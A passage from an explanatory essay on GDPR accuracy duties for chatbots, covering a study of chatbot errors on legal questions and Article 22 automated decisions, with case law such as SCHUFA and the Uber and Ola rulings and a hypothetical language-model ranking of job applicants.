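Bakker's simplest step is to ask the club to correct its page. Visitors and companies that later scrape the page will then see 1985. The correction won't change copies in existing training sets or anything a model has already learned from them.

The developer can add an output filter, which checks the text before the user sees it. This is quick and prevents much of the harm. But a filter that looks for "3 May 1958" will miss an answer that gives Anna Bakker's age as 68, and one that blocks everything about her also suppresses correct information, including information about other women with the same name. noyb objects that blocking leaves the false data in the system. That is true if the model has memorised the date. If the model generated the date without having memorised it, there is no stored date to remove, although the model may generate a wrong one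 again.

Retraining on a corrected text removes the influence of the old page. Developers are unlikely to do this for one person, so the correction would have to wait until the next model. Even then the answer could be wrong, because a single line on one page may not be enough for the model to learn the right date.

A cheaper method is to edit the weights directly. Nolte and colleagues used a technique called MEMIT to change the name of the American president in GPT-J 6B, a small open model. The edited model gave the new name in response to the test prompts, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same. But it still mentioned the old name when asked a related question. So an edited chatbot might correctly answer "When was Anna Bakker born?" but get "Which board members were born in the 1950s?" wrong.

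With live web search, the program finds the club's corrected page and adds its text to the model's input. This can correct the output immediately without changing the weights, as it apparently did for Holmen. The correction depends on the search finding the right page and the right Anna Bakker, and on other websites not having copied the old date.

For Bakker, it makes sense to correct the page, delete the line from the training text and use web search, with a narrow filter in case the wrong date keeps appearing. A developer that did all this would have a good argument that it had taken every reasonable step. Engelfriet's doubt about erasure is still justified for the weights, because filters and web search do not remove what a model has memorised, and editing is unreliable.

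Users have duties too. ICTRecht's *Richtlijnen gebruik ChatGPT*, a one-page set of rules from Engelfriet's firm, advises people not to use the chatbot to look up or check facts, and to double-check any personal information it produces. An employer that copies Bakker's wrong date into a personnel file becomes the controller for that file and must keep it accurate.

### ICTRecht's test of legal answers

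In February 2025 Engelfriet's firm published its own measurements of how often chatbots go wrong, though on questions of law. Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues (2025), in *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?*, put 75 questions from five fields of law, at three levels of difficulty, to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. They used simple prompts without follow-up questions to see what an ordinary lawyer would get. They asked the free versions every question twice in December 2024 and the paid versions once in January 2025.

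Experienced lawyers graded the answers. For accuracy, a correct fact or reference that the question called for earned a point, a wrong one cost a point, and a missing one made no difference. They graded relevance and completeness separately. The paid versions received these average marks for accuracy, out of ten:

| Field | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
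| Contracts | 7.1 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Intellectual property | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Employment | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Company law | 8.2 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The models did well on privacy questions, possibly because the GDPR applies across Europe and there is a lot of text about it. An easy question was which rights data subjects have. A medium one was whether a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest, and a hard one was who must report a data breach during an airline's advertising campaign on social media. The free versions scored between 7.4 and 9.8 on the easy questions, but only between 1.8 and 5.3 on the medium ones. The paid versions scored between 6.0 and 9.5 on the medium questions.

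Even the good answers contained errors that a lawyer could easily miss. The paid versions of ChatGPT and Claude regularly cited the right case with the wrong number. All the systems overlooked that a public authority can't rely on legitimate interest for its public tasks. They also had trouble telling a controller from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. In other fields, the systems sometimes invented judgments or articles of law. Caspers and colleagues recommend checking that every cited source exists, and their results support this well.

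The ranking of the systems is less reliable. Each field had only about five questions per level, so one bad answer could change a mark considerably. An answer could also leave out the main point without losing marks for accuracy. The study names ChatGPT as the best system for contracts, although its own table puts Gemini slightly ahead. It did not test human lawyers for comparison. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

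The marks also don't show how likely a model is to make false statements about people. A model can learn from a great deal of text about the GDPR, but perhaps only one page about Bakker. A lawyer who receives a wrong case number can look it up, but Bakker may never find out what a chatbot has told someone else about her.

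## Automated decisions and profiling under Article 22

A bank or employer that relies on a chatbot's answer can deny Bakker a loan or a job. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions when no person has a real part in them. Engelfriet's handbook has a heading on automated decision-making and GDPR compliance, but no known text gives his position on Article 22. The closest known texts are two undated columns he wrote for the Dutch legal news site Advocatie.

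In one of them, Engelfriet discusses the credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in the United States, after complaints that women received lower limits than men in the same financial position. He suspected that software had searched a mass of data for anything that correlated with poor repayment, though he made clear that he was guessing. Leaving out the column for sex would not help, because the software could find a pattern typical of women elsewhere in the data, for example in regular purchases of sanitary towels. Such a pattern consists of many factors, so removing one would not solve the problem, and the result is hard to explain to a customer. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, so the card is a poor example of a well-known problem.

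Engelfriet stated his position most clearly in the other column, about AI in the courts, where he wrote that "computer says no" is legally unacceptable, even if there really is no explanation. He wanted AI systems to show how they reached a result, for instance with a decision tree or a list of relevant factors. He would let robot judges handle only standard cases, because they compare a case with earlier ones and have no feel for unusual circumstances. He thought people must always be able to raise such circumstances and have a human judge look at them. His description fits software that sorts cases by resemblance better than it fits current language models, which can often follow a new argument, but his demand for an explanation and a human judge doesn't depend on that description.

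### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The decision need not come from a public authority. Stevens and Groeneveld (2024), in *Garbage in garbage out*, give ending a contract and refusing housing benefit as examples of legal effects. For other effects, the criteria in European guidelines are whether the decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation would normally not qualify.

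A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In a 2022 answer about credit checks, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that human intervention must not be symbolic. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The GDPR does not prohibit profiling in itself. A shop that infers from Bakker's purchases that she plays chess is profiling her. It needs a lawful basis and must inform her, but Article 22 doesn't apply if the shop only uses the inference to choose which catalogue to send. If a bank's software refuses her a loan because of a profile, the bank has also taken a decision. An organisation can also take a decision without profiling, for example when its software rejects every late application.

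Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, but the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Pinsent Masons lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Law & More's *Automated decision-making* explains that a company relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data.

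Engelfriet's proposal for the courts resembles these safeguards, but under Article 22 a company must first qualify for an exception. It cannot automate its standard cases just because it offers human review afterwards.

### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts how a consumer whose credit application had failed because of such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

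The Court held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone made the decision, the consumer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

That is a good reason for the ruling, but it has the awkward consequence that the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it blindly and only information when another investigates further. The agency may not know which bank does what. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow the score for it to count as a decision. It also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German scoring statute, whose validity that court doubted, could authorise the practice.

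In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court explained what people can ask for after such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

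This judgment gives legal force to much of Engelfriet's objection to "computer says no", but it does not require the decision tree or list of factors he had in mind. A company could tell a customer that she would have got the contract if her income had been 200 euros a month higher, without knowing why the software gave income so much weight. That answer is useful to her, but it would not reveal a hidden pattern that disadvantages women, which was Engelfriet's concern about the credit card.

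### Nominal review at Uber and Ola

Drivers for the taxi platforms Uber and Ola went to court to find out how the companies' algorithms treated them. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted their requests in three rulings. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, considers the rulings important for the right to an explanation. The court had to examine Article 22 because that right applies at least to the decisions the article covers. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to other decisions.

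Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software signalled fraud. It argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found these reviews merely symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber also could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information that the drivers needed to understand the decisions. The effects were clearly significant, since the drivers lost their income from the platform and could not earn back what they had invested. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply adequately, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

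The court also applied Article 22 to the system that matches Uber drivers with passengers. The system takes account of drivers' preferences and stops pairing a driver with a passenger who has given that driver a low rating. Although a single match matters little, the matches together determine how much a driver earns.

The Ola ruling went further, by treating a score as an automated decision. Ola's software scored each driver on the probability of fraud. The court held that the score itself was a decision because Ola's further measures depended on it and because a bad score was a serious accusation. It made no difference that one driver had a good score. Stevens and Groeneveld point out that this reasoning creates a difficulty, because if the score is already the decision, an employee who investigates afterwards comes too late to count as human intervention.

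The district court in The Hague took a more practical approach in September 2024. The bank Bunq used software to flag suspicious transactions, but an employee decided whether to investigate a flag, and staff then requested and examined documents. The court found this to be meaningful human intervention. This approach fits SCHUFA better than the Ola ruling does, because a flag that leads to a real investigation does not determine the outcome of that investigation.

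### A language model ranks 200 applicants

Suppose Anna Bakker is one of 200 applicants for a bookkeeping job. The employer has a language model rank all the letters and CVs by suitability. A recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five people for an interview. Bakker comes 140th and receives a standard rejection.

The ranking is profiling, because it evaluates how well Bakker would probably do the job. It also ended her application. The recruiter chose to stop at 20 without knowing anything about her, and no person compared her with the applicant in 20th place. The employer could argue that the model only sorted the letters and the recruiter set the cutoff, but her rank still determined the outcome at least as completely as a SCHUFA score determines the outcome of a loan application. Missing a chance at a job is a significant effect, even when there are 199 other applicants.

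For the top 20, whether the decision is automated depends on what the recruiter does. A recruiter who reads the letters properly and sometimes prefers number 17 to number 3 makes the decision. If the recruiter always invites the first five, the reading is probably a formality.

The employer then needs an exception for the other 180. Under European guidelines, automatic sifting may be necessary for entering into a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. That reasoning is hard to apply to 200 applications, which a recruiter could read in a little over 13 hours at four minutes each. Consent is doubtful too, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Unless the employer finds a law that authorises the ranking, it is probably breaching Article 22. PONT Data&Privacy's *Mogen wij AI gebruiken voor cv-screening of ranking van sollicitanten?*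 (2026) likewise describes AI ranking as lawful only under strict conditions, and lists the arrangements for human intervention among the things an employer must check.

Glancing at each remaining application for ten seconds would take half an hour and hardly improve the employer's position. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A recruiter who has only ten seconds per applicant may have the authority but lacks the capacity.

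Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. Stevens and Groeneveld suggest the reviewer could assess a case without knowing the AI's output. Here the recruiter would read all 200 letters before seeing the ranking, which takes the time the employer wanted to save. The model could still be useful as a check, for example by flagging a good letter that the recruiter had rated poorly.

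Bakker can ask why she came 140th. If the employer asks the language model, it will get a plausible explanation, but that may not be the real reason for the ranking. A better method is to rerun the ranking with one detail changed, such as a two-year gap in her CV, and see how far she moves. The employer would have to repeat this several times, because a language model can rank the same letters differently from one run to the next.

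### Whether a chatbot's answer can be a decision

Stevens and Groeneveld argue that, since Ola and SCHUFA, the output of generative AI can be an automated decision even if nobody takes an adverse measure. They mainly have in mind serious accusations, such as a chatbot's false claim that a journalist had committed the crimes he wrote about. In their view, Article 22 may then oblige the provider to make such output technically impossible. They compare this duty to an editor's responsibility and see it as a counterweight to the freedom they would give developers to scrape the web.

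They admit that the two rulings give clear guidance for only a few uses, where a loan or a measure against a worker depends on the output. They also cite the health lawyer Van Kolfschooten, who thinks SCHUFA may cover software that assesses whether a patient is suitable for a clinical trial, even if a doctor makes the final selection.

The objection to applying Article 22 to an ordinary chatbot is that its answer is not a decision. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a terrible accusation, but no bank or employer is known to have acted on it. The SCHUFA score counted as a decision only because lenders let it determine what they did. Stevens and Groeneveld also wrongly describe the Uber and Ola systems as generative AI. Those systems produced scores and matches for a particular business process, whereas the provider of a general chatbot rarely knows what a user will do with an answer.

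This objection is convincing when someone simply asks a chatbot about a person. The accuracy principle and defamation law deal with false accusations more directly, and a ban on all serious accusations would also suppress true ones. The objection fails once an organisation makes the output part of its own procedure, as Bakker's employer did. Article 22 then applies primarily to the employer, which decided to use the ranking. A company that sells a ready-made ranking service to recruiters could be in a position similar to SCHUFA's.

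### The Dutch dispute over risk selection

The Dutch tax authority uses software to select which tax returns and benefit applications an official should check, and it can settle the rest automatically. When the GDPR came into force, the Dutch legislature assumed that such selection did not always involve profiling or an automated decision. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, cast doubt on that assumption. So did the advocate general's opinion in the SCHUFA case before the Court of Justice.

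The classification matters because Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but not if they are based on profiling. If selecting someone for a check is already an automated decision based on profiling, the authority needs a specific law for it.

In October 2024 the AP advised that public bodies do not need a specific law if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The official must know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The public body must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. If the computer alone determines the consequences, the public body does need a specific law.

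MP Ergin asked whether the AP was being more lenient than the Court of Justice. The government replied, in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), that the advice is no less strict than SCHUFA. The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt then criticised the advice in a Dutch law journal, which led to more parliamentary questions. State secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered them in July.

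The AP's position is consistent with SCHUFA as long as officials really investigate and often find nothing wrong. It is harder to reconcile with the Ola ruling, in which the possibility of further measures was enough. The position also holds only if the selection itself does no harm. If an authority automatically stops a parent's benefit payments while it investigates, the parent is significantly affected before any official has looked at the case.

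### The proposed rewording

The Digital Omnibus would also change Article 22. The Commission's proposal replaces the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the situations in which such decisions are allowed, which are the same three as now. This would probably change little in practice, since the Court already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

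The proposed change to the contract exception is more important. Under it, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Bakker's employer would no longer have to explain why nobody could read 200 letters, but it would still have to give her a human review if she asked for one. The change would bring the law closer to Engelfriet's idea for the courts, in which machines handle the standard cases and people deal with the exceptions. Review on request would protect applicants who know that software rejected them and are willing to complain, but many people who receive a standard rejection just apply elsewhere.

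Like the clause on AI training, the rewording is not yet law in late 2026, so the present Article 22 continues to apply.
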